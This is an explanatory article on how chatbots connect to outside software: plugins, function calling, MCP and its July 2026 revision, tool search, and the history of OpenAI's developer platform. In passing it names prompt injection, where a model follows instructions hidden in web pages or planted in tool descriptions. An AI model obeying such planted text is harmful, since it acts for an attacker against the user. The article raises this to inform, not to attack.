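# Plugins, APIs and tools: connecting chatbots to outside software, and the capabilities this reveals

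## What does it mean to connect a chatbot to outside software?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a conversational product built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text using patterns learned from an enormous body of writing. A language model can draft a letter to an airline, but on its own it cannot send the letter or check whether the flight still leaves at nine. Software companies add these abilities by connecting the model to other programs, which has changed what people do with chatbots and what can go wrong.

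### Text in, text out

A model's knowledge comes from its training data, which doesn't include events after the data was collected or nearly anything that was never public, such as a customer's booking or a person's emails. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the post that announced ChatGPT's first connections to other companies' services, described this missing information as "too recent, too personal, or too specific" for the training data.

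A chatbot also needs outside software to act, because instructions in its text have no effect until another program carries them out. A model can write "I have refunded your ticket" without any refund being issued. OpenAI's help page *Plugins in ChatGPT* warns users who trade through Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, from inside ChatGPT that a reply in the chat does not confirm that a trade went through.

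"The model never runs anything on its own," Anthropic, the company behind Claude, tells developers in *How tool use works*. This has not changed since 2023, although models have improved greatly. The model writes out, in a fixed format, which operation to run and with what values. The developer's program, or in some cases a server at Anthropic, then runs the operation and sends back the result.

"Text" is now a slight simplification, because current models also accept images and files. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* explains that an outside program may also return an image or a file as its result. But the model's output is still data, and something else has to act on it.

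Many tasks need no connection to outside software. Anthropic advises developers not to use tools for summarising, translating or answering general-knowledge questions, because the model can do these from its training and each call to an outside program takes time.

### Two directions

An application programming interface, or API, is a documented way for one program to send requests to another and get answers back. A weather service with an API lets an outside developer's program request tomorrow's forecast for Oslo and receive the numbers without a web page or person in between. APIs are much older than chatbots. They are used with chatbots in two places, and a travel site can illustrate both.

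Suppose the travel site receives hundreds of emails a day from customers who want to change a booking. Its engineers write a program that adds the booking details and the site's rules on changes to each email, then sends it all to a language model. The program uses a model API, which lets outside developers send text to a model and pay for its replies. The model returns a draft answer, and the program controls whether the draft goes straight to the customer or to a clerk first. The customer may never learn that a model wrote the first version. In this direction, an outside program calls the model, and the model is one component in somebody else's product.

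A chatbot can also call an outside program. For example, a user might ask for the cheapest flight from Oslo to Lisbon on Friday. The model's training data doesn't include Friday's fares, but the travel site has supplied a tool, which is a function outside the model that the model can request. The model writes a tool call, which is structured text that names the tool (say, `search_fares`) and gives the values to pass to it (Oslo, Lisbon, the date). A program around the model forwards the request to the travel site and adds the returned fares to the conversation, and the model uses them to write its answer. Two travel companies, Expedia and KAYAK, were among the first partners when OpenAI launched plugins in March 2023.

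The program around the model is called the host. It shows the model which tools exist, runs the calls and returns the results. The ChatGPT app is a host. The documentation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard described below, uses the word in the same way and gives Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code as an example.

The host supplies the context, which is all the text the model receives for writing its next reply, including the user's messages, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier calls. While writing, the model has no other access to the outside world. If the fare search returns last week's prices without a date, the model cannot tell from that result that they are out of date. Context is also limited, and tool descriptions take up some of it. OpenAI bills developers for these descriptions as input and suggests, as a loose guideline, making fewer than twenty functions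 available at the start of a turn.

The two directions have a precedent in the web of the 2000s. *The three kinds of platforms you meet on the Internet* (Andreessen, 2007) distinguishes an "Access API", which lets an outside application draw on a service, from a "Plug-In API", which lets an outside application appear inside someone else's product. A website that pulled photos out of Flickr used an access API, and an app in a box on a Facebook profile page used a plug-in API. In both cases the developer's code ran on the developer's own machines, but developers using an access API had to attract their own users, while Facebook put plug-in apps in front of people who were already there.

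When an outside app broke, the error appeared on a Facebook page, and ordinary users tended to blame Facebook. Users would presumably also blame a chatbot that quoted a wrong fare, no matter who supplied the fare.

Products often make calls in both directions. The travel site's email program can give the model a tool for looking up bookings, so the site calls the model and the model's output triggers a call back into the site. The site's own program is then the host. Anthropic reports that the vast majority of its developers' tool use involves tools they defined themselves, which call into their own applications.

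### Plugins, apps, connectors, extensions

In a useful general sense, a plugin is a package that adds one or more third-party tools to a chatbot, though the companies have kept changing the label.

OpenAI began with "plugins" in 2023. By late 2025, its users were connecting services through "connectors". On December 18, 2025, the company announced in *ChatGPT — Release Notes* that connectors would now appear as "apps", and it changed its help pages to match. A plugin directory replaced the app directory after about half a year, on July 9, 2026, according to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business*. For Gemini, Google (2025) used the term "apps (fka extensions)", and by the following summer the term was "connected apps", as in Lowe (2026), *Now you can connect even more of your favorite apps and services*. Anthropic calls its version "connectors".

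These are mostly product names for the same arrangement, in which an outside service offers tools, the host describes them to the model, and the model writes calls to them. But the names aren't exact synonyms. OpenAI now uses "app" for the link to a service such as Slack, and "plugin" for a bundle that can hold several apps together with "skills", which are written instructions for carrying out a task. Some plugins hold only skills and connect to nothing. The word "plugin" therefore has related but different meanings in a 2023 article and a 2026 help page.

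Although the names vary, the way chatbots connect to outside software has become more uniform. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. A program that offers tools or data through it is called an MCP server. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025) compares the standard to USB-C, the connector that replaced many different cables. A shared standard reduces the amount of connecting software developers have to write. Linking five chatbots to twenty services would otherwise take a hundred pieces of software, one for each pair, but with a standard it takes only twenty-five, because each chatbot and each service needs a single adapter.

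Claude's connectors are MCP servers, and OpenAI, a competitor, also asks developers for MCP connection details when they submit an app (*Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). A travel site can therefore build its fare search once and offer it in both Claude and ChatGPT, though each company controls what it admits to its own directory.

### Reading, computing, acting

How much a connection matters depends on what the tool at the other end does. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, gathered 177,436 tools from public MCP servers and sorted them into perception, reasoning and action. In plainer words, some tools read, some compute, and some change something outside. Stein also separated narrow tools, which work in one constrained setting, from general ones that open up a whole environment such as the web or a desktop computer. Examples from the study show how far apart the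 corners lie:

| | Reads | Computes | Changes something outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Search Ticketmaster for tickets | Reason through a biomedical research question | Send cryptocurrency through Coinbase |
| **General** | Search the internet | Check any website for accessibility | Operate a computer by mouse clicks |

For the traveller to Lisbon, looking up fares is reading, converting kroner to euros is computing, and booking the seat is acting. She can ignore a bad fare quote, but a booking in the wrong name costs her money. The difference is even clearer with the Coinbase plugin, since OpenAI tells users that disconnecting it does not cancel a trade they have already submitted.

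The companies build this distinction into their products. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* lists settings that range from asking the user every time, to allowing read actions, then low-risk actions, and finally everything. OpenAI warns that the last setting carries elevated risk and offers it only for some apps and accounts.

Tools that take actions are now common. The services Google announced for Gemini in August 2026 include ones for renting a car and reserving dinner. Stein estimates that action tools' share of public MCP tool usage rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, largely because of general-purpose tools that operate a browser or a whole computer. The increase is clear, but the exact figures are less certain, because Stein inferred usage from downloads without observing whether anyone called the tools, and the data exclude private tools that companies write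 for themselves. Software development accounts for 90% of the downloads, so a typical action is closer to editing a file than to moving money.

Whether a tool only computes or also affects other systems can depend on where it runs. In 2023 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a code interpreter, which ran Python programs that the model had written. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that confines the effects of the code inside it, with no internet access. There the interpreter could analyse a spreadsheet or solve an equation. If the same interpreter had a network connection and the password to a company database, it could delete the database.

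Even when a chatbot only looks things up, it sends information out with each request. OpenAI restricted ChatGPT's early browsing plugin to GET requests, which fetch pages, so it could not submit forms. OpenAI said this reduced some risks but did not eliminate them.

An agent is a model that uses tools over several steps to pursue a goal. It might search for fares, check them against the user's calendar, book a seat and email the itinerary to her sister. How much it does without her approval depends, in Stein's analysis, on how the system is configured. How complicated a goal it can handle depends on the model and its memory, and what it can access depends on its tools. For example, ChatGPT can access a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser with her login, or a code tool with the right credentials. Even a very capable model cannot open files there without one of these.

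### What outsiders bring

A chatbot with connections in both directions is a platform, a product on which outsiders build and distribute their own products. Andreessen's test for a platform was whether outside developers could program it, and so adapt it to needs that its makers "could not have possibly contemplated". Zittrain (2008), in *The Generative Pattern*, defined generativity as a system's capacity for "unanticipated change" through unfiltered contributions from a broad and varied audience. The personal computer and the internet were the leading examples, because their designers had assumed so little about how people would use them.

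Chatbots fit that description only in part. OpenAI filters apps by reviewing them before it publishes them in ChatGPT's directory. The open market in MCP servers fits better. Stein found an unofficial Google Calendar server on the code-sharing site GitHub in December 2024, months before Anthropic (April 2025) and OpenAI (August 2025) built calendar tools into their chatbots. The companies could have imagined a calendar link, so this example shows that outsiders can be quick more than that they can be surprising. It is harder to explain why opening a model to outsiders reveals abilities and uses that its own maker did not foresee, despite having more access to the model.

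Zittrain noted that the openness of the PC helped both virus writers and people who wrote file-sharing programs, since either could do a great deal with a few lines of code. A model with tools reads pages written by strangers and may follow instructions hidden in them (an attack known as prompt injection). It may also be able to send email, spend money or run programs. What new harms do these connections make possible, and how much usefulness would be lost by removing them?

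## How does a model call an external program, step by step?

When OpenAI launched plugins in March 2023, it illustrated the format with a small program that keeps a user's to-do list. The format is no longer used, but the steps behind it have hardly changed, and this example is simple enough to show all of them.

### One request from start to finish

The developer of a plugin wrote a manifest, a short file describing the plugin to ChatGPT and its users. These were the main fields in OpenAI's example:

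| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `name_for_human` | TODO Manager | The name users saw |
| `name_for_model` | todo_manager | The name the model used |
| `description_for_human` | Manages your TODOs! | A short pitch to users |
| `description_for_model` | An app for managing a user's TODOs | Text for the model's context |
| `api` | /openapi.json | The location of the list of operations |
| `auth` | none | The login method |

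The remaining fields held a format version, a logo, a legal page and a contact address. When a user switched the plugin on for a conversation, ChatGPT added the plugin's documentation to the context. The manifest's `api` field pointed to a second file, which listed the operations the plugin could perform and the values each one accepted.

Today a developer usually gives the model one definition per tool. It includes a schema, which is a formal statement of the values the tool accepts, written in JSON, a plain-text format for labelled data. A tool for adding tasks might have this definition:

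```json
{
  "name": "add_todo",
  "description": "Add one task to the user's list. Call this only when the user asks to save a task.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "title": {"type": "string"},
      "due_date": {"type": "string", "description": "YYYY-MM-DD"}
    },
    "required": ["title"]
  }
}
```

The description looks like documentation, but it works as an instruction. Without its second sentence, the model might add a task whenever a user mentions a chore, and nothing in the schema would prevent that. Developers therefore put real effort into this text. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* contrasts a tool named `query_db_orders`, described only as executing an order query, with one named `search_customer_orders`, whose description lists what it can search by and what it returns. The second is much easier for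 a model to use correctly. (For the same reason, an attacker who controls a description can plant instructions in it.)

Suppose a user writes on Monday, December 7, 2026: "Remind me to renew my passport by Friday." The host sends the model this message, the tool definitions and today's date. Without the date, the model could not work out which Friday the user means. The model writes:

```json
{"name": "add_todo",
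 "arguments": {"title": "Renew passport", "due_date": "2026-12-11"}}
```

The model has only written some text and stopped, so nothing on the user's list has changed yet. In Anthropic's API, the response has the stop reason `tool_use`, which signals to the developer's program that there is a call to run.

The host can now check whether a tool with this name exists, whether the values fit the schema, and whether the user has allowed this kind of action. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) advised developers to ask the user for confirmation before a program sends an email, posts something online or makes a purchase.

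Whoever builds the host decides whether any of this happens. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 open-source applications on GitHub that connect models to tools through MCP. Only 37.2% made a tool call wait for approval, although 90.8% kept some log. NextChat, for example, recorded each call and passed it on without asking for approval, while ChatMCP opened a dialog that the user had to answer first. The sample leaves out closed products such as the ChatGPT app, so these figures may not hold for the hosts that most people use.

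If the call passes, the host sends an ordinary web request to the to-do service. It can attach the user's login credentials at this point, so the model never has to see them. The service saves the task and replies:

```json
{"id": "t_418", "status": "created"}
```

The host adds this reply to the context and sends the full context back to the model, including the original message, the definitions, the call and the result. The model can now use the result to tell the user that the task is on the list.

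Many requests need more than one round. If the user opens a new conversation on Thursday and writes "I've renewed my passport, tick it off," the model doesn't have the task's ID. It has to call a tool that lists tasks, find `t_418` in the result, and write a second call that marks that task as done. Errors also come back as text, so if the service rejects a date, the model can read the message and try again. The loop ends when the model writes a reply without a tool call or the host reaches its step limit.

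### How models learned to write calls

A model trained only on ordinary text is unlikely to produce a call in exactly the right format, so researchers tried several ways of teaching models to do this.

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) taught OpenAI's GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. At each step, the model received a summary containing the question, the visible part of the current page and a few other details. It then had to write one of a fixed set of commands, such as searching, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. Any other text was treated as an invalid action, which used up one of the model's permitted steps and had no other effect. The model started each step with a fresh context, so its only record of earlier steps was in the summary.

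To teach the commands, the team collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the same browser, and trained the model to imitate them. They also collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers and used them to train a second model to score answers. Their best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, but teaching the model this single tool took thousands of demonstrations.

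*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) avoided that cost by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. It gave Google's PaLM model three actions for using Wikipedia. `search` returned the first five sentences of an article, `lookup` found the next sentence containing a given phrase, and `finish` submitted an answer. Before each action, the model wrote a "thought," a sentence or two on the information found so far and what to look for next. The software then ran the action and added the result, called an "observation," to the prompt. Six examples were enough for a set of questions that required combining several articles, and three for a fact-checking test.

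Adding thoughts to actions raised the model's accuracy on the multi-article questions from 25.7% to 27.4%, but it scored 29.4% when it reasoned without access to Wikipedia. In a hand-checked sample, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without Wikipedia and none of the failures with it. With Wikipedia, the model more often reasoned badly, sometimes repeating the same thought and action, and 23% of its failures came from searches that returned nothing useful.

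*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later disputed why the method worked. It found that, on sequential decision tasks such as the text game AlfWorld, performance depended on how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task, rather than on interleaving thoughts with actions. Even swapping in synonyms could hurt the results. The finding undermines ReAct as an explanation of how models plan. It also suggests that a few examples in a prompt are an unreliable way to teach the loop of calls and results, though it isn't evidence against the loop itself, which every current system uses.

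In *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), the model produced its own training examples. The researchers at Meta gave GPT-J, a fairly small model, a handful of sample calls for each of five tools: a question-answering system, a calculator, Wikipedia search, a translator and a calendar. The model then went through a large collection of web text and inserted calls wherever they seemed to fit. Most of these calls were useless, so the researchers needed an automatic way to pick out the good ones.

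Their rule was to keep a call only if its result made the following text easier to predict. A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is low when it gave high probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. For a call at position *i* in a text, Schick and colleagues calculated

$$L_i(\mathbf{z}) = -\sum_{j=i}^{n} w_{j-i}\,\log p(x_j \mid \mathbf{z},\, x_{1:j-1})$$

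Here $x_j$ is the token at position *j*, and $\mathbf{z}$ is whatever extra text the model sees first. The weights $w$ shrink with distance and reach zero after five tokens, so a call had to help with the words immediately after it. The researchers kept the call if

$$L_i^- - L_i^+ \ge \tau_f$$

where $L_i^+$ is the loss when the model sees the call together with its result. $L_i^-$ is the loss without the result, taking whichever is lower of two cases: the model sees no call at all, or it sees the call but no answer. The second case matters because a question can give away part of its own answer, and the tool should get no credit for that. The threshold $\tau_f$ varied from tool to tool.

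One web page stated the length of the Nile. The model inserted the question "What is the approximate length of the Nile?" just before the number, and the tool returned 6,853 km, the same figure as on the page. This call scored 2.08. If the logarithms are natural, the result made the next few tokens about eight times as probable, on a geometric average.

The rule gave high scores to some useless calls. On a page that invited readers to "catch this fast train to success," the model searched Wikipedia for "Fast train success" and got back a passage about a Canadian rock band's single. That call scored 0.92. The rule also measures only whether a result helps predict the text, so a false answer would pass if the page contained the same error. Processing more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calls to the calculator.

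Schick and colleagues then trained the model on the surviving examples. When the model wrote a marker indicating that a tool's result should come next, the software paused it, ran the tool, inserted the result and let it continue. The model could not use one tool's output as the input to another, because every call in its training data had been generated separately. It therefore could not have ticked off the passport task, which takes two linked calls.

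Makers of commercial models also turned to training. ReAct had provided early evidence that this could work, since a small model trained on 3,000 successful examples outperformed a version of PaLM almost eight times its size that was only prompted. In June 2023 OpenAI released models that it had trained specifically to write tool calls. OpenAI's *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide* describes a further step, training models to use tools during the private reasoning they do before answering. These systems still produce thoughts and actions as in ReAct, but they no longer need examples in the prompt to do so.

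### Function calling and schemas

OpenAI's plugins worked only inside ChatGPT. In June 2023 the company released function calling, which gave the same ability to any developer using its model API. A developer's program sent the model the user's message and a list of functions, each with a JSON schema. OpenAI had trained the models to recognise when a message called for one of the functions and to reply with JSON that matched its definition. For example, a question about the weather in Boston became a call to `get_current_weather`, with a location and a choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The programmer Simon Willison, in the launch-day note *OpenAI*, described this as effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern.

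One use OpenAI suggested, extracting data from text, required no outside service. A developer could describe a function that accepted a list of names and birthdays, give the model a Wikipedia article, and read the details from the resulting "call." The function did not have to exist, because the developer only wanted the model to put the details in a set format.

Training makes correctly formatted output likely but not certain, and one missing bracket can stop a program from reading a call. To prevent such errors, software can limit the model at each step to tokens that fit the schema, a method called schema-constrained output. If a field accepts only "celsius" or "fahrenheit," the model cannot write "kelvin." Developers typically turn this on with a setting named `strict`.

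A call can fit the schema and still be wrong. If the model set the passport task for December 18, the date would be in the right format, but the user would get the reminder a week late. Schemas also include little about a service's conventions. In Anthropic's example of a tool for creating support tickets, the schema defines the due date as text but doesn't specify whether to write "Nov 6, 2024" or "2024-11-06," or when to include a customer's contact details. Anthropic now lets developers attach sample calls to a tool's definition. In its internal tests, this raised accuracy on complicated inputs from 72% to 90%.

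Tool calls can use any format that the model and the host share, not only JSON. OpenAI, for example, also supports "custom tools," which exchange free-form text with the model.

### MCP: one connection for many hosts

Function calling standardised the exchange between a model and the program around it, but not the connection between that program and the outside service, which MCP covers.

In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host creates a component called a client for each connection, and each client communicates with exactly one server. A host connected to a to-do list server and a calendar server would contain two clients. A server can run on the user's computer or on the internet.

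Besides tools such as `add_todo`, a server can offer resources and prompts. Resources are data that the host can load into the context, such as the current list of tasks. Prompts are templates, such as one for planning the week.

The host keeps the full conversation, and by design each server should receive only the information it needs. In the passport example, the to-do server would get the task's title and date, but not the user's earlier requests or the calendar server's results. This protection is incomplete because the model writes the values in each call and could copy private details into them.

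A shared standard saves more work as the number of products grows. Linking *N* chatbots to *M* services takes *N* × *M* custom connectors. With a shared standard, each chatbot and service needs only one connector, for a total of *N* + *M*. For five chatbots and 200 services, that is 205 connectors instead of 1,000.

These figures slightly overstate the standard's benefit, since few services would have built all five custom versions, and a standard connector still takes work. Model Context Protocol (2026) reports that developers spend most of their integration time on authorization, which means establishing who the user is and what the server may do for them. MCP also leaves many decisions to the host. As Majeed and colleagues point out, it does not require the host to ask for approval before running a tool. This helps explain why so many applications run tools without asking.

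### The July 2026 revision

MCP's designers first planned for a desktop application exchanging messages with a program on the same computer, and they gave the two a continuous connection. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) explains how this worked and why it became a problem. The client began with a handshake, in which the two sides exchanged version numbers and lists of features. The server then issued a session ID, which the client included in every later request.

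A popular online service runs many copies of its server and spreads requests among them. Under the old rules, only the copy that had issued a session ID had a record of that session, so the operator had to send each client's requests back to the same copy or store session data where all the copies could read it.

The version of July 28, 2026 removed the handshake and the session. Each request now includes its own version number and list of features, so any copy of the server can answer it. Engineers call such a protocol stateless, because the server can process each message without information from earlier ones.

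Some tasks do need memory. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) tells developers to handle this with explicit identifiers. In Jaiswal's example, a shopping tool creates a basket and returns the ID `bsk_8f3a`. The model includes this ID when it calls the next tool to add an address, and again when it confirms the order. The protocol's maintainers say they found this better than hidden session data because the model can see the ID and carry it from one tool to another. However, the model has to copy the ID correctly.

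The revision also changed how a server asks the user for input in the middle of a call. Previously, the server sent its question over a connection that had to stay open. Now it replies that it needs input, and the call ends. The client gets the answer from the user and sends the original call again with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this to confirm the cost of a new project with the user before creating it, and to check with the user before running a query that would delete data.

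For long jobs, an optional extension called Tasks lets a server return an ID immediately. The client can then check the job's progress, and *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) notes that the client can resume checking after a crash.

After these changes, the model still reads descriptions and writes calls, and a user would probably notice nothing. But developers have to rewrite servers that relied on session IDs. The maintainers have promised that features they retire from now on will keep working for at least twelve months.

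### When there are too many tools

When tools are easy to connect, people connect a lot of them, and each tool's definition takes up space in the context. Fifty tools with definitions of 200 tokens each add 10,000 tokens to a request. The host sends the definitions again each time it calls the model, so a task that takes ten calls includes 100,000 tokens of definitions.

Real definitions are often longer than that. Anthropic counted about 55,000 tokens for 58 tools from five common services, or nearly 950 per tool. Slack's 11 tools took about 21,000 of those tokens. Anthropic had seen definitions use 134,000 tokens before it made improvements.

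Caching cuts the cost because the company running the model can reuse part of the computation, and charge less for it, when a request begins with the same text as an earlier one. The July revision of MCP helps by having servers list their tools in a fixed order, since a reordered list would count as new text. But cached descriptions still take up space in the context and can lead the model to make mistakes. According to Anthropic, the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and filling in the wrong values, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`.

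With tool search, the host holds back most of the definitions and gives the model a tool for finding them. A model that needs to do something on GitHub searches for "github," and the host adds the few matching definitions to the context. In Anthropic's example, this reduces the context used before any work begins from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. In Anthropic's internal tests with large collections of tools, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4, and from 79.5% to 88.1% for the later Opus 4.5. The smaller gain for the newer model suggests that a crowded context affects better models less.

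OpenAI offers a similar feature for GPT-5.4 and later models. It adds the newly found definitions to the end of the context, so the earlier text stays unchanged and the cache remains usable.

Searching for tools adds a step, so Anthropic sees less benefit from it when there are fewer than ten tools. Anthropic's search checks names and descriptions, so a badly described tool may never reach the model.

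Tool results also take up space in the model's context. Anthropic describes a user who asks a model to fetch a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attach it to a customer record in Salesforce. In the ordinary loop, the transcript enters the context as the result of the first call, and the model then has to write the whole transcript again as a value in the second call. For a two-hour meeting, this could add 50,000 tokens, and the model may make copying errors.

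The alternative is for the model to write a short program that calls the tools itself. Suppose the user of the to-do manager asks which project has the most overdue tasks. The model could write:

```python
counts = {}
for project in list_projects():
    tasks = list_todos(project=project, status="overdue")
    counts[project] = len(tasks)
print(max(counts, key=counts.get))
```

With 20 projects, this program makes 21 tool calls, but the only thing that enters the context is the name of one project.

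Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* shows that the model still doesn't run anything. It passes the program as an argument to a code execution tool, which runs it in a sandbox. When the program reaches `list_todos`, it pauses, and the developer's software receives a request for that tool, as it would for an ordinary call. The result goes back to the paused program, and the model sees only what the program prints at the end.

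Calling tools from a program helps when the model can plan the calls in advance, but helps little when each step depends on a judgement about the last. In a test with 75 project-management tools, Anthropic found that this method cut billed input tokens by about 38%, with no change in accuracy. On simulated customer-service conversations, where the model usually needed one or two calls per turn and had to think about each result before the next call, scores stayed the same and the cost rose by about 8%.

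Keeping data out of the context can also protect privacy. Anthropic gives the example of a program that copies customers' email addresses from a spreadsheet to a sales database without passing them through the model. But the model can't detect problems in data it doesn't receive. If the to-do program counted cancelled tasks as overdue, the model would receive the wrong project's name with no sign of a mistake.

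The developer also has to run the code safely. A direct call can do only what one tool allows, but a program written by a model could contain almost anything, so it needs a secure sandbox, monitoring and limits on computing resources.

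## How did a model behind an API become a platform for other developers?

In June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, OpenAI announced its first commercial product, an API to its GPT-3 models. GPT-3 took in any English text and returned a continuation, which OpenAI (2020) called "text in, text out". Most other AI services of the time did only one job, such as transcribing speech.

A developer set the task by writing examples. If they wrote three restaurant reviews, each labelled "good" or "bad", and then a fourth without a label, the model would usually supply the label. It could also turn plain-English requests into Unix commands if the developer gave it examples of both, one of the uses VentureBeat reported at the launch. Because one interface could do so many jobs, the first customers had little in common, and included the search company Algolia, the study app Quizlet and Reddit.

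### Why OpenAI kept the weights

OpenAI could have published the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone with suitable hardware could run the model. The company gave three reasons for selling access through an API instead.

OpenAI had three reasons to offer GPT-3 through an API instead of publishing the model. The first was to raise money for research, and VentureBeat put the cost of training GPT-3 above $12 million. The second was to reach more small firms, few of which could have run a free copy. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up 350 gigabytes, far more than a single graphics processor could hold in 2020. The third was that OpenAI could cut off a customer who used the API for spam or harassment, but could not take back a published model.

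OpenAI admitted that it was hard to predict how its models would be used, and concluded that it was safer to begin with a few customers and widen access over time. It opened the API as a private beta, and developers needed its approval before their applications could go live. But the same uncertainty is also a reason to let more people in, since they can find uses that the maker can't predict. OpenAI seems to have seen this too, because it hoped the API would lead to products "hard to imagine today".

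Critics had already argued for open release in 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, the model before GPT-3. They complained that scientists without the money to rebuild the model could not replicate its results. The complaint also applies to an API, because researchers who use one can only send text and read replies, for as long as the company allows it. With the weights, they could look inside the network, retrain it, and run the identical version again in five years. OpenAI set up an access programme for academics, but tens of thousands applied and it admitted very few at first.

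Businesses had their own reasons to prefer open weights. A company that runs its own copy of a model doesn't need anyone's approval to launch a product, and no supplier can switch the model off.

OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in late 2019, after finding "no strong evidence" that people had misused the smaller versions. This supports the critics on GPT-2, but it is weak evidence about GPT-3, which was far more capable. It is also hard to tell how much the safety argument influenced the decision to offer an API in 2020, because the API also made money.

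Demand was strong in any case. By September 2020, OpenAI (2020) had received tens of thousands of applications to use the API.

### The first plugins

Companies had been building OpenAI's models into their products through its API for almost three years when, on March 1, 2023, OpenAI began offering ChatGPT's technology through the API too. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for business customers* (Kahn, 2023) lists the grocery service Instacart and the shopping platform Shopify among the first businesses to announce features built with that technology. Three weeks later, both companies were among the twelve launch partners for ChatGPT plugins.

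The plugin put Instacart in a weaker position. Instacart controlled what shoppers saw in its own app, but people used the plugin in ChatGPT, where OpenAI had that control.

The other ten partners were Expedia, FiscalNote, KAYAK, Klarna, Milo, OpenTable, Slack, Speak, Wolfram and Zapier. Skift's *Expedia and Kayak Offer Early Convergence of ChatGPT and Travel Booking* called it obvious that ChatGPT would become a platform like the iPhone with its App Store. On launch day, Willison (2023) thought plugins could make a thousand startups obsolete or launch a thousand new ones.

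Within eleven weeks, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had met about twenty developers, and one of them, Raza Habib of the software company Humanloop, had published a summary. That summary, *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman*, now contains only a short introduction and a notice that OpenAI asked for the rest to be taken down. *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF* (Rickard, 2023) preserves the main point. Altman reportedly believed that plugins, apart from the browsing one, lacked product-market fit, meaning that too few people wanted them enough to keep using them. Plugins would therefore not come to the API soon, although OpenAI had said in March that it planned to add them.

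This is a second-hand report of a private remark, but it matched the experience of at least one heavy user. Willison was using ChatGPT's browsing and code interpreter modes every day but had found no outside developer's plugin worth returning to. OpenAI had made both modes, and both were useful for almost any subject.

### Why the first attempt failed

According to Rickard, GPT-4 was unreliable at calling plugins because it picked the wrong ones or failed to chain several calls together. Even small error rates compound in a chain. If a model gets each call right nine times in ten, a task that needs five calls in a row succeeds only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

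People also had to pick their plugins by hand when they started a conversation. Someone who began by asking about the weather in Lisbon and ended up planning a holiday would have had to think of Expedia in advance or start again. Manual selection may have been a reasonable response to an unreliable model, since a model with fewer tools has fewer chances to choose the wrong one. But it left users to work out which tools they would need, which the chatbot was supposed to do for them.

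Even a perfect model would have been limited by the chat interface. Rickard pointed out that people who know what they want can often get it with a few clicks on a website, while those who don't will find it hard to steer a model towards it by typing. Choosing an aircraft seat, for example, takes one click on a seat map, but in chat the user has to read a description of the free seats and write a reply.

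Rickard offered these explanations as hypotheses, along with the possibility that nobody had yet built a plugin good enough to draw people in. Nobody has tested them separately, but the product's later history fits them fairly well, because OpenAI went on to change all three things.

### Custom GPTs

OpenAI next tried custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a specific purpose, and a GPT Store where people could find them. Creators wrote instructions, uploaded reference files and chose from ChatGPT's features, without writing code. Those with more technical skill could add "actions", which called outside APIs much as plugins had.

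People using a custom GPT didn't have to assemble a set of plugins for each conversation, because its creator had already done so. They still had to find the right GPT, and the results still appeared mostly as chat.

OpenAI asked plugin developers to move to custom GPTs and shut down plugins in 2024. The closing date is poorly documented, but plugins lasted about a year according to Killed by OpenAI, an unofficial list of discontinued products.

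OpenAI is now retiring custom GPTs too. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* says that people with personal accounts can no longer create them, and the standard retirement date for affected Enterprise workspaces is December 11, 2026. Creators can keep their work by moving it into a plugin. A developer who followed OpenAI's advice each time would have gone from plugins to GPTs and back to plugins in under four years.

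### Apps and plugin extensions

In October 2025 OpenAI launched apps in ChatGPT. *OpenAI launches apps inside ChatGPT, with new Apps SDK* lists the first partners as Booking.com, Canva, Coursera, Expedia, Figma, Spotify and Zillow. OpenTable was due to join within weeks. Expedia and OpenTable had also been partners in the launch of ChatGPT plugins in March 2023.

The interface was the most visible change. An app could show its own cards in the conversation, fill the whole screen with a map or a slide deck, or keep a video playing in a corner. VentureBeat described these options when OpenAI opened submissions to all developers that December. Someone looking for a house through Zillow could now see pictures and click on them. This largely answers the complaint about chat, since users can choose between typing and clicking depending on which is easier.

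In 2023 OpenAI wrote that it expected open standards to emerge for linking applications to AI, and described its plugin format as an early attempt at one. Anthropic's MCP became the standard that caught on, and OpenAI built its apps on it, so developers no longer risked all their work on a format that one company might drop a year later.

Models had also become much better at using tools, which made it practical to stop requiring users to select plugins themselves. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT now uses an installed plugin on its own when a request calls for it, and it can suggest one that the user hasn't installed.

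On September 29, 2026, at its annual developer conference, OpenAI announced plugin extensions, the current form of the product. An extension is a full application inside ChatGPT. The user opens it from the sidebar, works in it directly, and can ask ChatGPT for help with what's on the screen. Infobae, an Argentine news site, reported that more than 4,000 apps already worked with OpenAI's products.

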